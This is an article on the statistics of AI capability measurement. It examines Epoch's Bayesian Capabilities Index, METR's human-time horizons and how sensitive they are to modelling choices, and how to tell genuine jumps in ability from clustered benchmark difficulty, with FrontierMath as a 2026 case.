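$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1 - \mu)}$$

The fit estimates a separate noise level σ_b for each benchmark (a number, not the logistic function σ), so scores on noisier benchmarks count for less. The scatter also depends on the expected score, falling from σ_b at 50% to 0.44σ_b at 95%. In the new model, a five-point miss therefore counts for more near the top or bottom of the curve, whereas least squares gives it the same weight everywhere.

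Epoch gives capabilities and difficulties very wide, flat priors. For slopes and noise levels, it uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much these values vary, which makes the estimates for a benchmark with few scores more stable. An AI model's ECI is its average capability over thousands of draws of plausible values, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those draws. Since each draw contains every AI model, the share of draws in which one AI model is ahead of another gives the probability that it is truly ahead. This probability cannot be calculated from the two models' separate intervals, because an error in a shared benchmark's difficulty shifts both models' estimates in the same direction.

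Epoch applies the 130–150 scaling to each draw separately, so the two anchor models have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Errors in the estimated gap between the anchors therefore shift the scores of other models, especially those far from the anchors. If the true gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 5% wider than estimated, with all other distances unchanged, a model at 140 would drop by half a point and one at 174 by two points.

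### Perfect scores

A beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch clips such scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objected on 17 November that the results depend on the choice of these values, in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. No one, including Epoch, commented on the post.

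Epoch's published formulas are enough to show why such a dependence should exist. Write ε for the distance between the clipped score and 100%, which is 0.001 under Epoch's rule. The part of the log-likelihood that depends on ε is

$$\big((1 - \mu)\,\nu - 1\big)\ln \varepsilon, \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{4\sigma_b^2} - 1$$

If σ_b = 0.1, the centre of Epoch's prior, then ν = 24. For an AI model with a perfect score, raising the clip from 99.9% to 99.99% multiplies the support for an expected score of 95%, relative to one of 90%, by 10^(0.05 × 24), or about 16. This happens without any new evidence, and the recorded score changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Under least squares, the same change would make practically no difference, and clipping would be unnecessary.

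The table shows the effect on ability in an extreme case, where a perfect score on ARC-AGI is the only evidence about an AI model. The calculation holds the benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise fixed, with σ_b again at 0.1.

| A score of 100% recorded as | Best-fitting expected score | Best-fitting ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.4% | 162.7 |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 166.5 |
| 99.99% | 99.3% | 168.8 |

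The differences in ECI would be 2.6 times as large on a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML. Actual shifts should be smaller, since every AI model in the index has at least four scores in the informative range. However, perfect scores also affect the benchmark's estimated slope and noise, which in turn affect the positions of other AI models. The leading AI models are the most exposed because they have the most scores at or near 100%.

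The objection looks sound in principle. A fixed limit of 99.9% is hard to defend because it gives a perfect score on 30 questions the same value in the fit as a perfect score on 5,000, which is much stronger evidence. One common correction subtracts half an item, which would change the first score to 98.3% and the second to 99.99%. A response model that counted correct answers, as item-level IRT does, would need no clipping, but it would require the number of items and could not handle scores such as progress through a game.

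### New benchmarks and curves of the wrong shape

The newest benchmarks are usually so hard that most AI models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because the available scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Suppose the best AI model scores 2%. The benchmark's difficulty is then 1.0 units above that model's capability if the slope is 4, and 3.9 units above it if the slope is 1. At 0.55 units a year, closing the first gap takes less than two years and closing the second takes seven. It is hard to tell the two cases apart from scores between 0% and 2%.

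That accounts for uncertainty in both directions. A hard benchmark's estimated difficulty can be biased upward if the benchmark contains a few easy items. Suppose a tenth of the items have difficulty 0 and the rest have difficulty 4, all with slope 3. AI models with abilities 0 and 2 score 5% and 10%, and almost all of those points come from the easy items. A logistic curve through those two scores has a slope of only 0.38 and does not reach 50% until an ability of 7.7. The actual score rises steeply near the difficulty of the hard items and reaches 50% at an ability of 3.9.

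The mistake would then distort ability estimates. An AI model with an ability of 3.6 would score 31% on this benchmark, but an analyst using the old curve would estimate its ability at 5.6, two units too high. A joint refit with the new scores would raise the slope, lower the difficulty and bring the ability estimate back down. Until then, the AI model's scores on other benchmarks would limit the error. A long tail of very hard or faulty items has the opposite effect. Early scores rise steeply, so the fitted curve predicts that scores will soon reach 100%, but the real scores stall below that.

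Both cases arise because the logistic curve is symmetric, so its rise from 0% to 50% mirrors its rise from 50% to 100%. The curve also fits poorly when a benchmark has two equal clusters of items, even though these are symmetric too. On the benchmark described earlier, with half its items near −2 and half near +2, AI models with abilities −1 and +1 both score about 50%. Fitting a single logistic curve would give both models an ability of 0, although their abilities are two units apart.

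Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 87% of the variation in cross-validation, against 86% for the logistic curve, a difference too small to favor either. Since the cut-off line is also symmetric, the comparison does not test for skewed benchmarks or for plateaus. An index of 41 benchmarks should average out part of this misfit, because their bends and plateaus occur at different abilities. Much less of the misfit averages out at the frontier, where only a handful of benchmarks still have informative scores.

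### Differences in testing, and the choice of benchmarks

The scores that Epoch collects from outside sources are not always comparable, because evaluators use different prompts, amounts of computing and scaffolds (software that lets an AI model use tools or work in several steps). When a source lists scores for the same model under several settings, Ho and colleagues take the highest.

Such choices can matter as much as the AI model itself. In the early ECI table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on OTIS Mock AIME in its ordinary mode and 78% with a budget of 32,000 tokens for reasoning. Epoch lists the two settings as separate entries, with ECI scores of 138.1 and 142.5. If two outside sources used different settings and the response model did not account for this, it would treat the difference in results as noise or as a gap in ability. GPT-5 scored higher on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath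 at its high setting than at its medium setting, but its ECI was slightly lower at high (149.6) than at medium (150.0), because the index depends on all the scores available for each entry.

Developers may also publish only the results that make their AI models look good. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. Epoch also says the method still needs evaluation infrastructure that would make scores properly comparable.

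The last difficulty comes from treating a benchmark as one item. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the halves would together count twice as much as the original, even though no AI model had answered any new questions. The least-squares fit also gives a score based on thousands of questions the same weight as one based on a few dozen. The Bayesian revision helps with this second problem, since a benchmark with few questions should have noisier scores. It does not solve the first, because the likelihood still counts every score as separate evidence. The scale therefore reflects how benchmark builders have divided up their work, and a field with many similar benchmarks, such as mathematics, can weigh more heavily than anyone intended. Refitting on 100 random subsets of the benchmarks gave yearly gains between 0.43 and 0.64 units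 in 95% of cases, so the overall trend does not depend on any one benchmark. However, random subsets keep roughly the same mix of subjects as the full list, so they cannot show how a different mix would change the trend.

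## Can human completion time serve as the measure of difficulty?

The ECI has no natural unit. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's difficulty by the time it takes a skilled person. An AI model's time horizon is the human completion time of the tasks it solves at a given rate, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI model itself works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

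### Difficulties fixed in advance

Instead of estimating difficulties from the AI models' answers, METR fixes each task's difficulty beforehand, at the logarithm of its human time, and estimates only the numbers that describe the AI model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here t is the task's human time, h is the AI model's 50% horizon, and β is a slope. This is the 2PL formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that each AI model, rather than each item, has its own slope.

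The suite that METR used in early 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from a second to about 30 hours. Professionals attempt most tasks under the same instructions as the AI models, typically about four times per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid human times and uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

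Because the difficulties are already known, METR can fit each AI model separately. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from h and β:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the 80% horizon, the bracket equals 1/4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These values imply a slope of about 0.6. With twice that slope and the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would be nearly four hours.

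Holding the difficulties fixed solves two problems of ordinary calibration. A task that no AI model has solved still gets its own place on the scale, whereas a Rasch fit couldn't distinguish between such tasks. Testing a new AI model also leaves the horizons of older ones unchanged, whereas refitting the ECI can change older models' scores. The drawback is that the AI models' results can't correct a wrong difficulty.

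### Why a better performance can lower the horizon

In March 2026 METR published a study of how much the horizons depend on METR's modelling choices. The study focused on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any AI model, because the suite had few tasks hard enough to constrain its curve. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones.

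This happens because Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate those failures. With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives the model a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, so a failure there is unlikely but plausible. The altered data allow a slope of about 0.95, which raises the chance to 99.7% and would make the same failure less than one-seventh as likely. The two curves cross at five to six hours, where both give a success rate of about 60%. Beyond that point the flatter curve falls more slowly, so it reaches 50% at 12 hours instead of 9. Results on tasks longer than 30 hours would constrain that end of the curve, but the suite has no such tasks.

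The same mechanism explains an error that METR had corrected earlier that month. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which flattened the curves slightly and lengthened the horizons of the strongest AI models. Removing the penalty shortened recent horizons by up to 20%. METR also tried a reliability ceiling of 99.5% to allow for some failures on even the easy tasks. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 only to about 11 hours, which suggests that the ceiling was still too high to account for the failures.

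METR then compared several curves by how well they predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The logistic curve with one slope for all AI models did best on both measures of error, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed its advantage on 11 of 12 measures. The models' true slopes may differ, but estimating the differences from so few tasks adds more noise than information. With a common slope, the formula becomes a Rasch formula with known difficulties, up to the choice of unit. The curves no longer cross, so the AI models rank in the same order at 50% and at 80%. The common slope also lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 8 hours 20 minutes.

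### A handful of tasks at the top

Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 are public. Leaving out the public tasks changed most AI models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Training on the public tasks does not appear to explain the difference, since Anthropic told METR that it had not done this, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved four of these on 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 solved the same four on 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. These tasks reward repeated optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. METR concluded that a few tasks can have a large effect on a horizon, which seems right.

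The thin coverage began to matter before Opus 4.6. Most of the leading AI models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours (GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes), and few of METR's tasks fell in that range. The suite released in January 2026 added long tasks, but METR (2026) reported at the time that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times, and the other 26 had estimates.

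Errors in human times also bias the results. METR found that a single person's time falls within a factor of about three of the task's true length in 80% of cases, and an expert's estimate within a factor of four. The longest recorded times tend to be overestimates, so an AI model that solves a "20-hour" task may have solved a 12-hour one. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

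The next table compares these changes. The last column converts each one into months of progress, assuming horizons double every four months, which is roughly the recent trend.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10–11 h | under 1 month |
| Tasks under 15 minutes all counted as solved | 9 h | 1.7 months |
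| One slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | 2.1 months |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3.0 months |

All the changes are downward, but each is small compared with the uncertainty METR already reports. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equivalent to nearly 15 months of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives that interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

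Even a three-month change matters to anyone looking for jumps. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later. A four-month doubling time predicts a rise to 7.7 hours. The published estimate of 12 hours would be twice the expected increase, measured in doublings. The private tasks alone put Opus 4.6 at 7.2 hours, slightly below the trend. Both estimates lie well inside the confidence interval, so METR's data can't show whether this release was a jump.

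### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

In the common-slope fit, an AI model's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, with a slope of about 0.84. On a benchmark where every task takes people the same time, the horizon would have to double seven and a half times for the score to rise from 10% to 90%. At four months per doubling, that would take two and a half years.

A curve that shallow could come from noisy tasks or from wide differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. METR's results for GPT-5 point to differences in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the 26 AI models that Nguyen and Fithian studied, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were unanimous. If human time were the only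 task property that affected success and attempts were independent, only about 60% would be unanimous.

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, posted on LessWrong in February 2026, estimated the size of these differences. It used the 2PL and modelled a task's difficulty as a linear function of the logarithm of its human time plus a random term, estimated partly from the AI models' answers. One standard deviation of this term was equivalent to multiplying the task's human time by about 4.7. A ten-minute task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is thus as hard for AI models as an average 47-minute task, and one that is two standard deviations harder is as hard as an average task of nearly four hours.

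Some of that factor reflects errors in the human times, because the reanalysis treated every recorded time as exact. But timing errors can't easily explain all of it. METR's estimate of the error in a single person's time corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 per standard deviation, and averaging several people's times reduces that error. For tasks with only an expert's estimate, the factor is 2.9.

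### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

When tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, "80% success at one hour" can mean two things. Suppose an AI model solves a one-hour task of average difficulty 80% of the time, an easier one 97% and a harder one 35%. Its "typical" success rate, the rate on the average task, is 80%. Its "marginal" success rate, the rate on a task picked at random from the three, is 71%. The marginal rate is lower because the hard task lowers it more than the easy task raises it. At a 50% success rate the two effects cancel, so both definitions give the same horizon.

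At an 80% success rate, the reanalysis put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical horizon at 21 minutes and its marginal horizon at 0.8 minutes, while METR had published about 15 minutes. The marginal horizon is more useful to somebody about to give an AI model an unfamiliar task, so on these figures METR's number would be far too optimistic for that purpose.

A METR researcher replied that METR's method is already closer to the marginal definition. Its curve at one hour is fitted to every attempt at every task of about that length, including the hard ones, so differences in difficulty already flatten the curve. The reanalysis's author then withdrew the claim that METR computes typical horizons. Meanwhile, a statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian version that gave marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors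 in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

The 0.8-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with the reanalysis's own factor of 4.7. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the easiest 80% of tasks are those less than 0.84 standard deviations above the average difficulty. Even if every task had an exact threshold, the marginal horizon could then be at most 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7, times shorter than the typical one. The reported gap is a factor of 26, so something else in the calculation must produce the rest, perhaps averaging over tasks with very different slopes. METR's published 80% horizons may still be off by a factor of two, but the case for a larger error looks weak.

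### Four shapes of growth

The reanalysis also compared four paths for ability over time to see what kind of growth the data support: a straight line, which makes the horizon grow exponentially; a quadratic curve and a power law, which can both bend upwards; and a curve that levels off. On data up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, all four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting omitted data differed by at most six points on a logarithmic scale, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. But their forecasts differ greatly, because the levelling curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually do.

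The METR researcher objected that data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 were available, and guessed that this longer record would favour the straight line or a power law bending slightly upwards. The author added the older AI models and refitted all four shapes, and the scores then differed by at most three points. Growth also visibly speeds up at a kink in the longer record, which none of the smooth shapes follows well.

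METR says it prefers an exponential trend because that fitted the horizons of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did. It rejects a levelling curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That is a fair reason not to forecast a plateau, but it doesn't rule one out, because the early part of a levelling curve also looks exponential. The four-way tie is about the long-run shape of the trend. It doesn't show that progress from one release to the next was smooth, since the reanalysis lets each AI model deviate from the trend by a random amount.

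### A cluster hidden between two and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this straight-line relationship by replacing it with a flexible curve, requiring only that difficulty never decrease as human time increased. They fitted the curve to the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, allowing each task and each family of tasks to be easier or harder than its human time would suggest.

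The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Human times for tasks in that range differ by up to a factor of 15, yet on average the tasks are about equally hard for AI models. The flexible curve predicted results on held-out families better than the straight line on all 12 measures, though the uncertainty was large on some. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of which date from the GPT-4 era.

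Here too the tasks cluster in difficulty, but the choice of axis hides it. The tasks look well spread when plotted by human time, but an AI model whose ability grows steadily will pass through the flat stretch quickly, and its true horizon will jump from a few minutes to half an hour. Going from three minutes to 30 requires a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

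METR's published plot is mostly unaffected by this. Nguyen and Fithian linearly rescaled the abilities from their own response model and compared them with the logarithms of METR's horizons. The two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than METR's horizons agreed with the improved horizons. An AI model's ability estimate depends on its results on all the tasks, so a flat stretch in one part of the range hardly affects it. METR forces a straight line through that stretch, so it in effect plots ability and labels it in minutes. The smoothness of its trend is therefore better evidence about ability than about the length of task an AI model can handle. The labels could be quite inaccurate in the GPT-4 era.

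### When the tasks outlast the people

By May 2026 the suite had become too easy for the leading AI models, and METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones, such as designing new tests for AI models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. On one such task, grading philosophical arguments, AI models did worse than people.

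Longer tasks extend the scale but make its unit less reliable. METR can pay several engineers to spend an hour on a task, but it can't easily do that for a task that takes weeks. As estimates replace measured human times, the horizon becomes harder to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian add that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond the old range. Another flat stretch among the long tasks would make horizons jump, and a steep one would make them stall.

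The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on 29 November, carried the uncertainty about human times through to the final results. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at the recent pace. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratios between horizons, which determine the growth rate, stay the same.

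An error in human completion times can distort the growth rate only if it changes with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which the public data can't test. The engineers who did the easier tasks would then have needed longer than the recorded times on the harder ones, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the plot shows.

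Whether human completion time measures difficulty well depends on the kind of task. On METR's software tasks, it predicts AI success well overall. When METR tried the same approach on video understanding, the correlation was low, and other researchers found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of paid work, as Nguyen and Fithian recount. A task can take a person hours because it involves a lot of reading or typing, which adds almost no difficulty for an AI model. Where human time is a poor predictor, an analyst can still estimate difficulties from the AI models' answers, but can't state them in hours.

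## How can a real jump in ability be told from clustered difficulty?

On a single benchmark, a large gain in ability when item difficulties are evenly spread can produce the same scores, and even the same answer to every item, as a small gain when difficulties are clustered.

### One set of answers, two explanations

Suppose a developer releases four AI models at six-month intervals, and they score 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% on a ten-item benchmark where every item has an exact threshold. Either row of this table reproduces the scores.

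| Explanation | Abilities of the four AI models | Difficulties of the ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 1, 2, 8, 9 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5 |
| Clustering | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 1.5, six between 2 and 3, 3.5, 4.5 |

In the first row, the middle step in ability is six times as large as the others, while in the second, ability grows at a constant rate. Squeezing the part of the scale between 2 and 8 into a single unit turns the first row into the second. The AI models and the items move together, so each model still answers the same items correctly. Applying any increasing function h to all abilities and difficulties also leaves the answers unchanged, because θ ≥ b exactly when h(θ) ≥ h(b).

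Fitting a response model doesn't distinguish a real jump in ability from clustered difficulty, because the model estimates item difficulties from the same answers that show the jump. Using a cluster in those estimates to explain away the jump is therefore circular. Suppose the first two AI models fail all six of the middle items and the last two solve them all. A Rasch fit gives items with the same number of solvers the same difficulty, so it shows a tight cluster even if the true difficulties are evenly spaced from 2.5 to 7.5. The two-parameter logistic (2PL) model can also give those six items very steep curves, so that a small increase in ability is enough to explain the change.

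A fit to overall scores has the opposite bias. A single logistic curve converts the four scores into log-odds of −2.2, −1.4, 1.4 and 2.2. Changing the curve's slope scales all three steps equally, so the estimated middle step is always 3.4 times as large as the others, even if ability grew steadily.

Noise in the answers helps a little. Under the Rasch formula, an AI model with ability 2 solves an item of difficulty 2.5 on 38% of attempts and one of difficulty 7.5 on 0.4%, so repeated attempts would show that the six items differ in difficulty. But this only works if the Rasch curve has the right shape. If the item curves can take any shape, we can squeeze the scale as before and redraw the curves to match.

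### Intermediate AI models and second benchmarks

AI models of intermediate ability provide some of the missing evidence. They might be smaller versions, partly trained versions or weaker rivals, and their release dates don't matter. Each one that solves some of the six middle items and fails others helps separate those items by difficulty. The number of such models is also informative. If ordinary releases are spread evenly over the ability scale, about 60% of them should score between 20% and 80% under the leap explanation, because that range covers six of the ten units. Under the clustering explanation, only about 20% should, because the range covers one unit in five. This comparison depends on the assumption of an even spread, which needs support from outside the benchmark.

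A second benchmark with a different difficulty distribution can provide that support. In the joint response model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain in ability raises a benchmark's log-odds by the gain times the benchmark's slope:

$$\Delta \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b\,\Delta C$$

A real jump in ability raises scores on every informative benchmark, in proportion to each benchmark's slope. When an ordinary gain in ability crosses a cluster of items of similar difficulty, scores jump only on the benchmark that contains the cluster.

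Suppose the frontier usually gains 0.28 units of ability per release, and the score on benchmark X goes from 20% to 80% in one release, a rise of 2.77 in log-odds. Benchmark Y stood at 40% before the release, and the scores of many earlier AI models show that its slope is 1.

| Explanation | Slope of X | Step in ability | Predicted score on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 1 | 2.77 | 91% |
| Clustering | 10 | 0.28 | 47% |
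| Some of both | 3.4 | 0.81 | 60% |

The score on Y shows how much of the rise on X came from ability. If that score were 60%, the release would be a jump in ability about three times the usual size, and X would also be a steep benchmark.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contains a real pair of this kind, two benchmarks that test whether an AI model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, the score on ExploitGym rose from 30.3% to 42.4%, a gain of 0.53 in log-odds. The same log-odds gain on ExploitBench would have raised the score from 78.5% to 86%, but it reached 100%. Either the ExploitBench score rises much more steeply with ability, or something other than ability helped. OpenAI raised the concern that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the results, and ran further tests on newer ones.

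The cross-benchmark test easily detects a step ten times the usual size, but not one twice the usual size. In the example above, a double-sized step would put Y at 54% instead of 47%. The typical prediction error in the paper by Ho and colleagues is about 10 percentage points per score, so the difference between two AI models' scores has an error of about 14 points. If the errors were independent, an analyst would need about 16 benchmarks like Y for a seven-point difference to reach two standard errors.

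Scores on several benchmarks can also rise together without a leap in ability. If many benchmark builders filter their items against the same AI models, those items may cluster at the same difficulty, and a small gain in ability would then raise all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues similarly warn that a quick succession of saturated benchmarks can mislead, because scores alone don't show how steeply each benchmark responds to ability or how the benchmarks' difficulties compare. The best check on a suspicious rise is therefore a benchmark built at another time or by another method, on which current AI models score neither close to zero nor close to 100%.

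### Detecting simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well joint fitting detects an acceleration in ability. They simulated successive AI models whose ability grows steadily until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. A typical run had 600 AI models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. Each AI model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% were kept. They then estimated abilities from the scores, fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

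With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months when it affected all AI models. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up made little difference, and a fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

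The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there is a 10% chance beforehand that progress has really doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm raises that chance to only 23%. Epoch AI's public summary of the work calls the detection reliable and leaves out the false-alarm rate, but the paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. The same caution applies to the near-doubling that the method found in real data for 2024.

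The simulations test for a lasting change of pace, which is easier to confirm than a single jump because every later release adds evidence. If ability normally grows by 0.55 units a year, doubling that rate puts ability about 0.14 units above the old trend after three months and 0.55 above it after a year, while a one-off jump of 0.14 stays the same size. The simulated benchmarks presumably follow the smooth curve that the fit assumes, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for real benchmarks with plateaus and clustered difficulty.

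### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden jumps in plots of scores against AI model size rather than release date. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note that Wei's group listed 137 such abilities. On a typical plot, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs steeply.

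In a 2023 reply, Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. They found the jumps mainly on tasks scored by exact match or multiple choice, and proposed smoother measures, such as the number of wrong tokens in an answer.

Low resolution can hide early progress too, since an AI model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will normally score zero. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) dealt with this by sampling answers until one passes, which makes very small success rates measurable. Some abilities stayed hard to predict even then. The paper also argues that multi-step reasoning, a common explanation for emergence, should make performance grow more slowly than the usual scaling law implies. Two of its tasks used test sets of only 20 questions, each written to test one skill, and the paper acknowledges that their difficulty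 may hardly vary, which would itself produce a sharp rise in scores.

Wu and Lo, who sorted questions by difficulty, also checked whether the jumps remain under a smooth measure, the squared gap between 1 and the probability the AI model assigns to the correct option. On this measure, the jump on Persian-QA, a set of questions in Persian, became a smooth rise, but the jumps on MMLU and an arithmetic test remained. All-or-nothing scoring may therefore explain the Persian-QA jump, but it can't fully explain the other two.

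Clustering remains a possible cause of the arithmetic jump, because a smooth measure changes the shape of each item's curve without spreading out the difficulties. It is a poor explanation for MMLU, where Wu and Lo found that opposite trends on easy and hard questions had kept the overall score flat. They tried to forecast the jumps using only models below the point where the rise begins. They split the questions into three groups by difficulty, extended the trends of the easiest and hardest groups, and averaged the two. On three datasets, this predicted the later rise better than a single S-shaped curve. However, they judged by eye where the rise begins and chose the shape of each trend after seeing the patterns, so the result is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

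Later studies trained the same AI model many times from different random starting points. Berti and colleagues report that the scores can form two peaks, with some runs acquiring a skill and others not, while the average over many runs changes gradually with scale. A researcher who trains only one model of each size would see a jump when a run happens to acquire the skill.

Even when every run faces the same items, clustered difficulty can make the score curve steep enough to turn a single-peaked spread of ability into two peaks in the scores. Suppose the runs' abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, centred on the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope is 10. Nearly two-thirds of the runs will score below 20% or above 80%, and only about one in nine will score between 40% and 60%. On a benchmark of the same skill with slope 1, 82% of the same runs would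 score between 40% and 60%. If the scores still had two peaks on the shallower benchmark, the runs' abilities would themselves be split, and clustering could not explain the split.

Berti and colleagues think researchers shouldn't use benchmark curves to settle the dispute. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers could find a compact mechanism inside the AI model that explains it, and they say most of the 137 abilities have not been tested this way. This definition is reasonable for people who study how AI models work, but a forecaster still needs to know whether a score will jump, which can happen with or without such a mechanism.

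### FrontierMath in 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's research-level mathematics benchmark, went from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most. Todd admits that one mistake was thinking in percentage points. When scores are low, steady progress takes them from 2% to 4% in about the same time as from 10% to 20%.

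The benchmark itself changed during those months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version, released on 12 June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 300 problems in the main set, Epoch corrected 123 and removed 5. If every error had made its problem impossible to get right, no AI model could have scored above 57% on the old version, and a score of 40% would have been 70% of the maximum. The true effect is probably smaller, since some errors may not have affected the answer.

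An early ECI table from Epoch AI can be used to estimate what steady progress would have produced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined as 130 on the index, scored 1% on FrontierMath, and GPT-5, at 150, scored 25%. A logistic curve through these two points can be extended to 166, the score with which GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The table extends the curve under two assumptions about the errors in the old version.

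| Errors in the old version | Slope | Predicted score at ECI 166 | ECI gain implied by a rise from 40% to 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless | 0.17 | 85% | 18 points |
| All made the problem impossible | 0.19 | 94% | 10 points |

The frontier trend of 14 ECI points a year predicts a gain of about 10 points over those months. FrontierMath scores therefore rose nearly twice as fast as the trend predicts if the errors were all harmless, and almost exactly on trend if they were all fatal. The close match in the second row is partly luck, because a rounded score of 1% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. Varying the score within that range is alone enough to move the first row's prediction from 80% to 91%.

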